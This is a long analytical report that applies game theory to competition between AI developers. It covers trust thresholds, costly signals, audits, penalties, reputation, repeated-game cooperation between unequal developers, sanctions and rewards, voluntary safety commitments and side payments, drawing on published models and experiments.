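A developer may know its rival's technology and share its view of the danger, yet not know whether the rival will keep a promise to slow down. Honesty is then what game theorists call a type, a private characteristic that other players can only guess. An honest developer keeps its promise to slow down as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, while a dishonest one makes the promise and then races.

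Honest and dishonest developers may differ in their incentives rather than their moral character. In the RAND model, a country has a selfish reason to break its promise if D, its expected gain from racing against a restrained rival, is greater than c, its expected loss from the added danger, but not if D is smaller than c. A rival that can't observe D or c doesn't know which kind of country it is facing.

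### How much trust restraint requires

Let q now be the probability that a rival keeps its word. Restraint is worthwhile for an honest developer only if q is at least D/c, the threshold given earlier for the RAND model. In the example with D = 2 and c = 5, restraint is worth 7q − 1 on average and racing is worth 2q + 1, so q must be at least 0.4.

This report derives the threshold from the RAND payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the payoffs, and list private information as a possible extension of their model.

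Developers with different payoffs need different amounts of trust to hold back. One with D = 2 and c = 10 needs only 0.2, while one with D = 4 and c = 5 needs 0.8. Suppose two such developers are both honest, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is. The first would hold back if it could count on an honest rival to do the same. But the second doesn't trust the first enough, so it will race despite being honest. If the first understands this, it will race too.

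### Why promises are not enough

A dishonest developer loses nothing by making a promise. If promises persuaded rivals to hold back, every dishonest developer would make one, so a promise alone should leave q unchanged. A signal is credible only if honest developers are more willing to send it than dishonest ones. A signal that requires a large sacrifice can fail this test, because a dishonest developer may be willing to give up more than an honest one to gain trust.

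Suppose that both developers race if there is no trust, and that a rival holds back once it trusts a developer. An honest developer then holds back too, and moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint is worth c to it. A dishonest developer keeps racing, now alone, which is worth its own D compared with a mutual race.

| Developer | D | c | Gain from being trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 5 | 5 |
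| Dishonest because it underestimates the danger | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dishonest because it values victory highly | 7 | 5 | 7 |

A public sacrifice of 3 would distinguish the honest developer from one that underestimates the danger. But the developer that values victory highly would give up as much as 7, so no sacrifice of equal size for both would distinguish the honest developer from it.

The honest developer's gain is smaller still if it doubts its rival's honesty, because holding back exposes it to exploitation. If it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its rival is honest, its gain falls from 5 to 2.2. With the same belief, the dishonest developers gain 1.2 and 4.2.

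A better signal burdens a cheating developer more than an honest one. Admitting inspectors, for example, is a minor inconvenience for a developer that is keeping its promise but may ruin the plans of one that is secretly racing. Giving up computing power that is useful mainly for racing would have a similar effect.

### Building trust in steps

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studies how states that distrust each other can exchange such signals. He concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to convince the West that his country's aims had changed.

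Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with two rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which here means restraint. Both types get 0 from a mutual race and −1 from holding back alone. An honest player gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing alone, while a dishonest one gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone. In a single round, an honest player would need to trust its rival with a probability of at least 0.5. (This is D/c again, with D = 1 and c = 2.)

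The stakes of the first round can be larger or smaller than those of the second. Suppose trust is only 0.3, and in the first round honest players hold back and dishonest ones race. In the second round, an honest player holds back only if both players did so in the first. The table gives a player's total expected payoff over the two rounds for each choice it can make in the first round.

| Stakes of round one relative to round two | Honest player: restrain or race | Dishonest player: restrain or race |
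|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 or 0.06 | 0.52 or 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.30 | 0.20 or 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 or 0.60 | −0.20 or 1.20 |

When the first round matters little, a dishonest player does better by holding back, because this earns its rival's trust, which it can exploit in the more valuable second round. When the first round matters too much, even an honest player won't risk holding back. When the two rounds matter equally, the honest player holds back and the dishonest one races, so players can tell from the first round who is honest.

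With trust of 0.3, this separation works if the first round is worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. A suitable range exists however low trust is, because both types lose equally from being exploited but only the dishonest type prefers exploiting a rival to cooperating with it. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. With trust of 0.1, the first round must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the second, so a small misjudgement of the stakes would make the signal fail.

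Theorists known as offensive realists doubt that such signals work in practice, because they think states can't read each other's intentions confidently and must assume the worst. To test the two views, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. Honest pairs reached mutual restraint in the second round most often when the first round had intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. But the rate peaked at just over 40 per cent when all levels of trust were combined, and at 54 per cent when players started with trust of two-thirds. The model predicts 100 per cent in most of the conditions tested.

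Excessive suspicion explains part of the shortfall. Honest players raced in the first round 43 per cent of the time in conditions where holding back was the better choice. In some of these conditions, those who raced later identified their rival's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who held back. Lower initial trust also made cooperation less common, although Kydd had argued that players could overcome it by choosing smaller first steps. Experienced negotiators might do better than students, but the results suggest that people may still distrust a signal that would convince a fully rational rival.

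### What an audit can show

An audit gives a developer evidence that does not depend on its rival's willingness to take a risk. Suppose the developer will cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 0.4 chance that its rival is honest, but it currently puts that chance at 0.3. An auditor then checks whether the rival is keeping its promise. Honest developers always pass, and dishonest ones pass half the time.

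Out of 100 such rivals, 30 are honest and all pass, and 35 of the 70 dishonest ones pass. A developer that sees a pass should therefore raise its trust to 30/65, or 0.46, which is enough for restraint. A failure proves that the rival is dishonest.

Acting on this result brings a modest gain. At trust of 0.46, restraint is worth 2.2 on average and racing 1.9. The rival is still more likely to cheat than not, but mutual restraint is valuable enough to justify the risk. Both developers also need to pass, and each needs to know the other's result, because an honest rival that still distrusts the developer will race.

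How much a pass proves depends on how many dishonest developers slip through.

| Dishonest developers that pass | Trust after a pass, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 64% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.81 |

An audit must catch at least about 36 per cent of dishonest developers to change the decision of a developer that needs trust of 0.4, and almost 90 per cent if the developer needs 0.8. Passing a second audit raises trust from 0.46 to 0.63 if the two audits miss dishonest developers for unrelated reasons, but does not raise it if the same trick defeats both.

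An audit may also fail an honest developer by mistake. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises trust to 0.44 instead of 0.46, and a failure lowers it to 0.08. The risk of losing most of the trust others have in it could discourage an honest developer from volunteering for an audit.

A larger reward for passing an audit may increase the share of dishonest developers that pass. *Trust, cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* argues that the more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason hostile states have to imitate it, and the less their cooperation reveals about their intentions. Similarly, if access to partners or markets depended on an audit, dishonest developers would put more effort into deceiving the auditor. In the example, if this raised their pass rate from 50 to 80 per cent, a pass would no longer justify restraint. The reward might still be worthwhile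 if it led dishonest developers to behave safely instead of just appearing to.

### Detection and penalties

A penalty can make a dishonest developer keep its promise without changing what it wants. Let d be the probability of detecting a breach and P the penalty, in the same units as the other payoffs. If its rival is sure to hold back, the developer gains D − c by cheating, so it keeps its promise if dP is at least D − c.

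With D = 2 and c = 1, the gain from cheating is 1. If inspectors detect half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2, and if they detect one in ten, it must be at least 10. Better detection can therefore replace a very large penalty that nobody could enforce.

The temptation is greater if the developer doubts its rival. If the rival keeps its word with probability q, cheating gains D − qc, because the developer can avoid the added danger only when its rival also holds back. It therefore complies when

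dP ≥ D − qc.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of 2 makes the developer comply only if it is certain that its rival will comply. A penalty of 4 makes it comply whatever it expects its rival to do. The penalty also benefits honest developers, because it reduces the level of trust they need, from D/c to (D − dP)/c, where d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty. With D = 2, c = 5, d = 0.5 and P = 2, that level falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

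Whoever sets the penalty has to guess how strong the temptation is. A penalty of 4 is enough for the developer in the earlier table that values victory highly (D = 7 and c = 5) only if that developer is certain its rival will comply. The penalty would have to be 14 to work whatever the developer expects its rival to do.

A country that cheats might also escape punishment by winning the race. In the RAND example, a country that races alone wins three times out of four. If the winner can ignore any penalty, the penalty affects it only in the remaining quarter of cases, so the penalty needed to deter cheating on a trusting rival rises from 2 to 8. Early detection is especially valuable because others can still respond before the race is over. Abraham and colleagues note that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival is not cooperating.

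### Reputation before a final breakthrough

Reputation can restrain a dishonest developer when no outside authority can. But in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, the standard prediction is that both players race in every round. In the last round, neither has a reputation to protect, so both race. Both know this in the round before, so they expect no later benefit from holding back and race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

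*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a little uncertainty about types can overturn this prediction. Suppose there is a small chance that a player is a conditional cooperator, who starts with restraint and then copies the other player's previous choice. An ordinary player, who cares only about its own payoff, then has reason to act like a conditional cooperator for much of the game. The number of rounds in which either player races has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator, but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, both players therefore hold back in most rounds.

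The RAND payoffs with c = 1 show why universal racing breaks down. In each round, mutual restraint gives each player 6, a mutual race gives each 5, and a player that holds back alone gets 3. Suppose a player thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is a conditional cooperator, and that any other rival always races. The player can test its rival by holding back until the rival races, then racing in the last round regardless. Compared with always racing, the test loses 2 if the rival always races, because the player gets 3 instead of 5 in the first round. If the rival is a conditional cooperator, the test earns 1 more in every round except the last.

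The expected loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Over 40 rounds, the expected gain is 0.05 × 39 = 1.95, so the test is worthwhile. With a 20 per cent chance of a conditional cooperator, it would be worthwhile in a game of 10 rounds. Once players are willing to test each other, an ordinary rival can also gain by holding back, since racing would reveal its type and end the other player's restraint.

This incentive disappears if one breakthrough is worth more than the reputation. Suppose a developer with a good reputation expects 20 more rounds of mutual restraint, each worth 1 more than a round of mutual racing. It would do better to give up that reputation for any single gain above 20. If the breakthrough ends the competition, as the arrival of AGI does in the RAND model, no later rounds remain, so even a small gain outweighs the reputation. Developers that foresee the decisive step may also start racing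 before it, because each expects the other to do so.

A developer that is unsure which step will be decisive may show some restraint, because if it races too early it loses its reputation and may still have a long competition ahead. This restraint weakens as developers get better at recognising the decisive step.

A good record on small matters is also weak evidence of how a developer will act when the stakes are highest. In Kydd's model with trust of 0.3, the first round reveals a player's type only if it is worth at least 0.6 times as much as the second. If the final breakthrough were worth 100 times as much as an earlier step, a dishonest developer would have a strong reason to behave well on that step. Keeping a promise to publish safety reports, for example, would not show that a developer would give up a chance to win the race. Inspections would therefore be needed most at the final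 stage, because earlier good behavior is a poor guide to what a developer will do then.

### Sanctions and rewards

In the models so far, a developer's type is fixed. In an evolutionary model, teams copy whichever strategy is most successful, so how many teams cheat depends on the rules they face. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model to compare sanctions with rewards.

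The simulations start from the short race described earlier, in which unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the dilemma zone lies between disaster probabilities of 0.33 and 0.78. The prize is 10,000, a safe team pays 1 in each round, and the two competitors share a market revenue of 4.

Han and colleagues add two strategies, both of which always play safe:

- A punishing team slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it.
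- A rewarding team speeds up a rival that was safe, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

Both give up some of their own speed to do this. The effect of punishment depends on how much speed each side loses. The thresholds below follow from the model's payoffs when the prize is large.

| Speed lost by the punisher | Speed lost by the unsafe team | Disaster probability above which punishers tend to spread |
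|---|---|---|
| No punishment | No punishment | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | Any |

Punishment can work even when the punisher gives up its own chance of winning, as in the third row. The punishment also stops the unsafe team, so unsafe play no longer earns the prize. Punishers then spread wherever the teams would be better off if they all played safe.

In the last row, the punisher's speed falls to 0.7 and the unsafe team's to 0.5, so the punisher wins. Punishers then tend to replace unsafe teams even when there is no risk of disaster and the teams would earn 50 per cent more by all being unsafe. In the simulations, highly efficient punishment makes unsafe play less common at low risk but does not eliminate it, because safe teams that never punish can spread among the punishers, and unsafe teams can then exploit them. Han and colleagues call the reduction over-regulation,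 though their measure of welfare leaves out harm to the public.

Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to sustain. If a reward adds 3 to a safe team's speed and reduces the giver's by 1.5, the threshold at which rewarding teams tend to replace unsafe ones falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a safe team does better by accepting rewards and giving none, so rewarding teams remain rare. They reduce unsafe play mainly by helping other safe teams spread. At low risk, unsafe teams then replace the safe ones, so rewards do not suppress risk-taking that benefits the teams.

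In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the giver substantially but speeds up the recipient by much more. When both strategies are available, punishing teams displace rewarding ones. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions once it is known to be very dangerous.

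### Voluntary safety commitments

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing only teams that break a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study this option in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their model, two teams can agree before each race to play safe throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and a team that refuses faces no punishment for unsafe play. Joining may carry a small cost.

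| Strategy | Joins the agreement? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also joins, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival that breaks the agreement |
| Committed non-punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also joins, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Dishonest | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe without an agreement | No | Always safe |

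An openly unsafe team can no longer exploit a committed one, because the committed team also plays unsafe if its rival refuses to join. The thresholds, which show how much difference this makes, follow from the same simplified payoffs and leave out the cost of joining.

| Contest | Disaster probability above which the committed team tends to spread |
|---|---|
| Committed punisher against an openly unsafe team | 0.33 |
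| Committed punisher against a dishonest team, cheap punishment | Any |
| Committed punisher against a dishonest team, expensive punishment | 0.60 |
| Committed non-punisher against a dishonest team | 0.78 |

(Cheap punishment costs the punisher 0.3 of its speed and expensive punishment costs it 1. Both reduce the dishonest team's speed by 1.)

Against openly unsafe teams, commitments remove the dilemma zone, because committed teams spread whenever teams would be better off if all of them were safe. Below a risk of 0.33, openly unsafe teams do better, and the agreement doesn't stop them. Commitments therefore prevent the over-regulation that punishment would otherwise cause when it is effective and does little harm to the punisher.

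Dishonest teams are the remaining problem. If punishing others sets a team back heavily, dishonest teams can spread at risks below 0.60, including much of the dilemma zone. Committed teams that never punish make the problem worse, because they benefit from other teams' punishment without sharing the burden and are easy to exploit. In simulations by Han and colleagues, which fit this pattern, openly unsafe teams dominate at low risk, committed punishers at intermediate risk, and teams that are safe without an agreement at high risk. Some cheats still survive when punishment is inefficient.

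An outside institution can punish teams that break their promises, so honest teams no longer have to give up speed to do it. Han and colleagues find similar benefits from commitments in this case. The institution doesn't need to know how dangerous the technology is before it acts, because teams decide for themselves whether to join. But it does need to detect broken promises reliably and slow the cheating team down before the race ends, and Han and colleagues assume it can do both.

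Commitments also work in this model partly because committed teams race against anyone who refuses to join. With two teams, this protects an honest team from exploitation. If several developers compete in one race, a single refusal could lead all the others to abandon safety, unless they can keep the agreement among themselves. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two teams to later work.

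## Repeated interaction between unequal developers

A penalty can make a dishonest developer keep its promise, but in an AI race there may be nobody with the power to impose one. Developers that compete over many rounds can instead punish a broken promise by racing in later rounds. This threat can work between selfish developers that know each other's payoffs exactly, so it does not depend on reputation or uncertainty about anyone's type. But it has to deter each developer separately, and some would gain more from cheating or lose less in a race.

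### The threat of future racing

Suppose two developers choose between restraint and racing in every round, with no known last round. A developer's payoff in each round is R if both show restraint, P if both race, and T if it races while the other shows restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values the next round relative to this one. It is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the competition may soon end.

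The simplest threat is called a grim trigger. Both developers hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race forever. A developer that keeps to restraint gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating for one round. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. The threat is believable because each developer's best reply to racing is to race.

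Now let R = 3 and P = 1 for both developers, but T = 4 for the leader and T = 6 for the follower. The follower gains more from racing alone because it would probably lose if both moved at the same pace. The table shows the results at a discount factor of 0.5.

| | Lowest δ for restraint | Value of restraint at δ = 0.5 | Value of cheating at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.33 | 6 | 5 |
| Follower | 0.60 | 6 | 7 |
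| Leader, after giving up 0.5 per round | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| Follower, after receiving 0.5 per round | 0.50 | 7 | 7 |

Without a transfer, the leader would continue to show restraint but the follower would cheat. The leader can foresee this, so both race from the start. A model that treats the developers as identical could wrongly predict that restraint is barely possible, because two developers with the average T of 5 would each need a discount factor of only 0.5.

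Moving 0.5 of R from the leader to the follower in each round brings both thresholds to 0.5. The leader had more reason to cooperate than it needed, and the transfer gives the surplus to the follower. A larger transfer would make the leader cheat, and no transfer works if the discount factor is below 0.5. (This assumes that cheating ends the payments and leaves T unchanged.)

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. A family of results known as folk theorems shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Unequal developers may therefore agree that restraint is better than a race but still disagree about how much each should hold back.

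### When one developer is more patient

Developers may also differ in their discount factors. A company that must raise money next year may care less about later rounds than a state or a company with large reserves. If cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.33 from each developer, one with a discount factor of 0.3 will cheat however patient its rival is.

Two players who differ in patience can also trade over time, an opportunity that Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) analysed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. If the impatient player takes more of the benefit early and the patient one takes more later, both can do better than under any fixed division.

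Suppose that mutual restraint produces a total of 6 per round, that P = 1 and T = 4 for both developers, and that their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. An equal division gives each developer 3 per round. If the impatient developer instead gets 4 in the first round and 2.5 in every later round, its payoffs are worth as much to it as a steady 3.25 per round. The patient developer gets 2 in the first round and 3.5 in every later round, which is worth as much to it as a steady 3.35.

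The trade has a limit because the impatient developer must still want to cooperate after receiving its early reward. At 2.5 per round, its threshold is exactly 0.5. If the later payments were any lower, it would take the first payment and then race. Lehrer and Pauzner found that, for similar reasons, players cannot sustain some divisions that would leave both better off, even when both are very patient.

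In an AI race, an arrangement that rewards the impatient developer first would be weakest later, when the technology is more powerful. It also depends on the patient developer believing that the later rounds will take place.

### Price agreements between unequal firms

Economists have studied the same problem in price-fixing, where firms keep prices high as long as none of them undercuts the others. The incentives to cheat are similar, although price-fixing harms the public and restraint on AI may benefit it. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002), in *Capacity constraints, mergers and collusion*, found that unequal production capacity makes collusion harder to sustain when the industry's total capacity is limited.

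In a small example, two firms with no production costs serve 100 customers, each of whom will pay up to 1. Together the firms can supply 150 customers, and they divide the 100 in proportion to capacity. If a firm undercuts the agreed price, it sells all it can, and then a permanent price war begins.

| Capacities | Firm | Agreed profit (R) | Profit from undercutting (T) | Profit in a price war (P) | Lowest δ |
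|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 75 | Either | 50 | 75 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 100 and 50 | Large | 66.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 100 and 50 | Small | 33.3 | 50 | 25 | 0.67 |

The large firm is hard to punish because its rival can supply only 50 customers. The other 50 have to buy from the large firm even in a price war, so it never earns less than 50. Giving the large firm more of the market would reduce its incentive to cheat, but the small firm would then cheat.

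An AI follower with little computing power may be in a similar position. If it can't serve the leader's customers, carrying out a threat to compete harder would do the leader little harm. But the comparison leaves out shared danger, which gives a follower another way to hurt the leader.

### Social dilemmas among unequals

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated cooperation between players that differ in more than one way. In every round, each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to contribute to a common pool. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, r, and the players share the total equally. If two players both have r = 1.6, a contribution of 1 returns 0.8 to each, which leaves the giver 0.2 worse off but the pair 0.6 better off.

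In a two-player game, full contributions from both can be an equilibrium only if each player's δ is at least

(2 − own r) × own endowment / (other's r × other's endowment).

This is the earlier condition with this game's payoffs filled in. A player with a large endowment saves a lot by withholding it, and a partner with a small endowment can withhold little in return.

Hauser and colleagues tested the model online with 436 people, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair had 100 tokens per round between them, and each player knew the other's endowment and productivity. They played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50 per cent chance of taking place. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula, and the other results come from Hauser and colleagues' supplementary data.

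| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for each player | Share of endowment contributed | Surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 72% | 43 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 and 0.08 | 49% | 29 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.08 and 0.37 | 73% | 44 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 and 0.12 | 74% | 55 |
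| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.03 and above 1 | 46% | 23 |

Inequality reduced cooperation when one player had too little to gain from cooperating. In the misaligned treatment, the richer player gets 72.5 if both players contribute everything and 75 if neither contributes anything. A partner's threat to stop contributing cannot deter the richer player from withholding its own contribution, because the richer player is better off if both stop. These richer players contributed 40 per cent of their endowment on average, compared with 63 per cent for their poorer but more productive partners.

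The richer and poorer players also seem to have had different ideas of a fair contribution. In 12 per cent of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 of its tokens and the richer one gave 25 of its 75, which was the same amount but only a third of what it had. In the aligned treatment, most of the richer players instead matched the share their partner gave.

When players differ in productivity, some inequality in endowments makes cooperation easier to sustain, but cooperation always fails if one player holds nearly everything. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation under equal endowments requires a discount factor of at least 0.37. Giving the more productive player about 69 per cent of the total lowers this threshold to 0.17 for both players. As with the transfer from leader to follower, the best division equalises the players' thresholds. With three players whose productivities are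 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, full cooperation under equal endowments requires a discount factor of at least 0.43. It therefore fails at 0.3, although some unequal divisions can sustain it there.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. Aligned inequality produced a larger surplus than equal endowments for the same productivities (55 compared with 44), but players contributed almost the same share in both treatments. The extra surplus came from giving more tokens to the more productive player.

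Unequal endowments alone reduced contributions even though the richer player's threshold was 0.75, which patient players could meet. Mistakes may explain why. Under a grim trigger, one accidental breach ends cooperation forever, so the strategy does badly in simulations where players sometimes err. Win-stay lose-shift, a more forgiving strategy, does better. After a mismatch in contributions, both players withhold for one round and then cooperate again. But with endowments of 75 and 25 and equal productivities, this punishment is too mild to deter the richer player, who gains 15 by cheating and loses only 5 in a round without contributions.

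For AI developers, endowment could represent resources, and productivity could represent how much one developer's restraint benefits the others. Inequality would then do the least harm if restraint by the best-resourced developer also mattered most for safety. If the main danger came from a poorly resourced follower, the leader would give up a lot for little benefit, as in the misaligned treatment.

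The experiment had no prize for finishing first, and the average bonus was $1.70, so its contribution rates are weak evidence of how often developers would cooperate. The model also excludes games in which payoffs jump once total contributions pass a threshold. An AI catastrophe might involve such a threshold, and in these games players can have a reason to cooperate even in a single round.

### When a breakthrough ends the game

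None of these models includes a breakthrough that ends the competition, but Abraham and colleagues add one to a repeated version of the RAND model. Two countries choose their pace in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and the countries receive interim payoffs from ordinary AI and continue. Otherwise AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model, and the game ends. The model has no separate discount factor because p already determines how much later rounds matter.

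Let R, P and T now be the interim payoffs. As before, D is the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival, and c is the cost of a race. Under a grim trigger, restraint is an equilibrium when

c + p(R − P)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)D + p(T − P).

The left side is the value of mutual restraint compared with a mutual race from now on. The right side is the extra gain from racing alone for one round before the rival responds. Cheating improves a country's chance of winning only if AGI arrives in that round, but it leads to a race that brings a loss of c no matter when AGI arrives.

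Repetition can therefore sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the interim payoffs make no difference and that D = 2 and c = 1, as in the original example. The countries can then sustain restraint if the chance of a breakthrough in each round is below 50 per cent. This depends on retaliation, because if each country had to choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrived, both would still race.

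Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs. If the payoffs differ, each country must meet the condition using its own payoffs. The next table uses the leader and follower from the first example, with interim payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and T = 4 or 6.

| What is at stake when AGI arrives | Leader holds back if the chance of a breakthrough per round is below | Follower holds back if it is below |
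|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 40% |
| D = 2, c = 1 | 59% | 42% |
| D = 7, c = 1 | 37% | 30% |
| D = 7, c = 5 | 71% | 62% |

The first row reproduces the standard thresholds of 0.33 and 0.60. A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain, and a greater danger makes it easier. In every row, though, the follower gives up restraint first as a breakthrough becomes more likely.

A round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice a breach and respond. Few people would put the chance of AGI arriving within, say, three months as high as 30 per cent, so quick detection could keep developers well within these limits. The result is much less secure if detection takes years.

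Cooperation also depends on mutual restraint being more profitable than a mutual race before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues point out that when AGI is unlikely in any one round, the condition reduces to R, the payoff from mutual restraint, being greater than P, the payoff from a mutual race. Real developers may earn more from a race, since better models attract customers and investment. If so, the prospect of many more rounds makes restraint harder to sustain, because holding back means giving up the higher profits for longer. Developers would then hold back only if their fear of the eventual danger outweighed those profits.

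The chance of a breakthrough is constant in this model, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If developers knew when that chance would pass the follower's limit, and if D were greater than c and T greater than R, restraint would unravel backwards from that date, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date makes this less likely. A large enough danger does too, because restraint can be an equilibrium even in the round when AGI arrives if c is greater than D.

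### Can a follower punish a leader?

All these conditions can hold only if the leader does worse in a race than under mutual restraint. In the first example, the leader gets 3 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race. The leader loses less from a race when the follower is weaker.

| Leader's payoff from a mutual race (P) | Lowest δ at which the leader holds back (R = 3, T = 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
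| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | None |

A follower can lower P by taking the leader's customers, by threatening to overtake the leader, or by creating a danger to them both. The first two require the follower to have some capability. Stafford and Trager model a leader that shares technology in return for the follower's restraint, and they show how the threat of being overtaken disappears in that model. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both race from then on.

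In one example, each researcher has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the decisive one. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the other loses 4. If the follower is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the deal because it no longer fears a race enough to cooperate.

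Lower stakes do not help here. If the loser's penalty is 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap but the leader would not, because losing the race is no longer bad enough to worry it. This result comes from one set of values, but it shows that a follower's threat depends on how bad defeat would be for the leader as well as how likely it is.

The follower's threat to race can also fade during an agreement. If the leader pays the follower to do no research, the gap between them grows until the leader can safely stop paying. A follower that expects this may resume racing while it still has a chance, and a leader that expects the follower to do so may never make the deal. Sharing technology can avoid this problem by keeping the gap constant.

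A follower whose research is dangerous can have some power over the leader even when it is far behind. Stafford and Trager find that if the follower's research would cause severe enough accidents, the leader keeps sharing technology however large the gap is. In the RAND model, too, either country can impose the cost c by racing. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower adds no danger until it catches up, so it can't threaten a distant leader this way. Where the threat exists, it gives followers a perverse incentive, because a follower known to be careful has less power over the leader than a reckless one.

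A leader may have the opposite problem: it can punish a follower but has no incentive to do so. In the example from Roussel and colleagues with C = 2.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader gets 0.48 by pausing while the follower races and 0.37 by racing too. A threat to race forever would not be credible, because racing would leave the leader worse off in every round. If the developers faced the same choice repeatedly, the leader might still race briefly to get the follower to pause again, since mutual pausing gives the leader 0.88. This would require that neither an accident nor a victory end the contest.

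## Agreements and side payments among unequal parties

A follower that can't punish a leader may still hold back if the leader offers it a side payment, which is money, access or another benefit that one developer gives another in return for restraint. Side payments matter most when developers gain very different amounts from safety, because those that gain little have little reason of their own to show restraint.

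### When one developer gains most

Some safety work is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it, including those who did not contribute. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, its rivals become safer too. Each developer would therefore prefer somebody else to do the work.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group with one large beneficiary may escape this problem. If one member gains more from the good than it costs, that member will provide it alone, and the others will benefit for free. A group of equals may get nothing, even if its members would gain just as much in total.

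Suppose five developers can each carry out one safety measure at a cost of 10, and every measure benefits all five. If each developer gains 4 from every measure, a measure is worth 20 to the group but only 4 to the developer that pays for it, so nobody acts. Now suppose the gains are 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The total is still 20, but the first developer gains more than the cost and acts alone. It is left with 2 after paying, and each of the others gets 2 without paying.

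This outcome is better than nothing but far from the best. If all five acted, their total payoff would be 50 instead of 10. The four small beneficiaries won't act by themselves, because each would spend 10 on a measure worth only 2 to it.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

No higher authority can make states keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists usually assume that members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

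In the example with equal gains of 4, three developers can form such an agreement. Each measure is worth 12 to the members together, so all three act and get 12 − 10 = 2 each. If one left, a measure would be worth only 8 to the other two, so they would stop and the one that left would get 0. An outsider gets 12 from the three measures without acting and would get only 6 by joining, so it stays out.

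An agreement between all five would give each of them 10, but any of them could get 16 by leaving. The other four could threaten to stop cooperating too, as in the grim trigger. But once one had left, the four would get 6 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would agree to drop the threat. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that countries able to negotiate will always reconsider threats of this kind. This rules out many of the cooperative outcomes that folk theorems allow.

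This example has the same structure as Barrett's model, in which the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by each country's gain from one measure. Here the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5, so three developers join. The next table uses different values for the gain.

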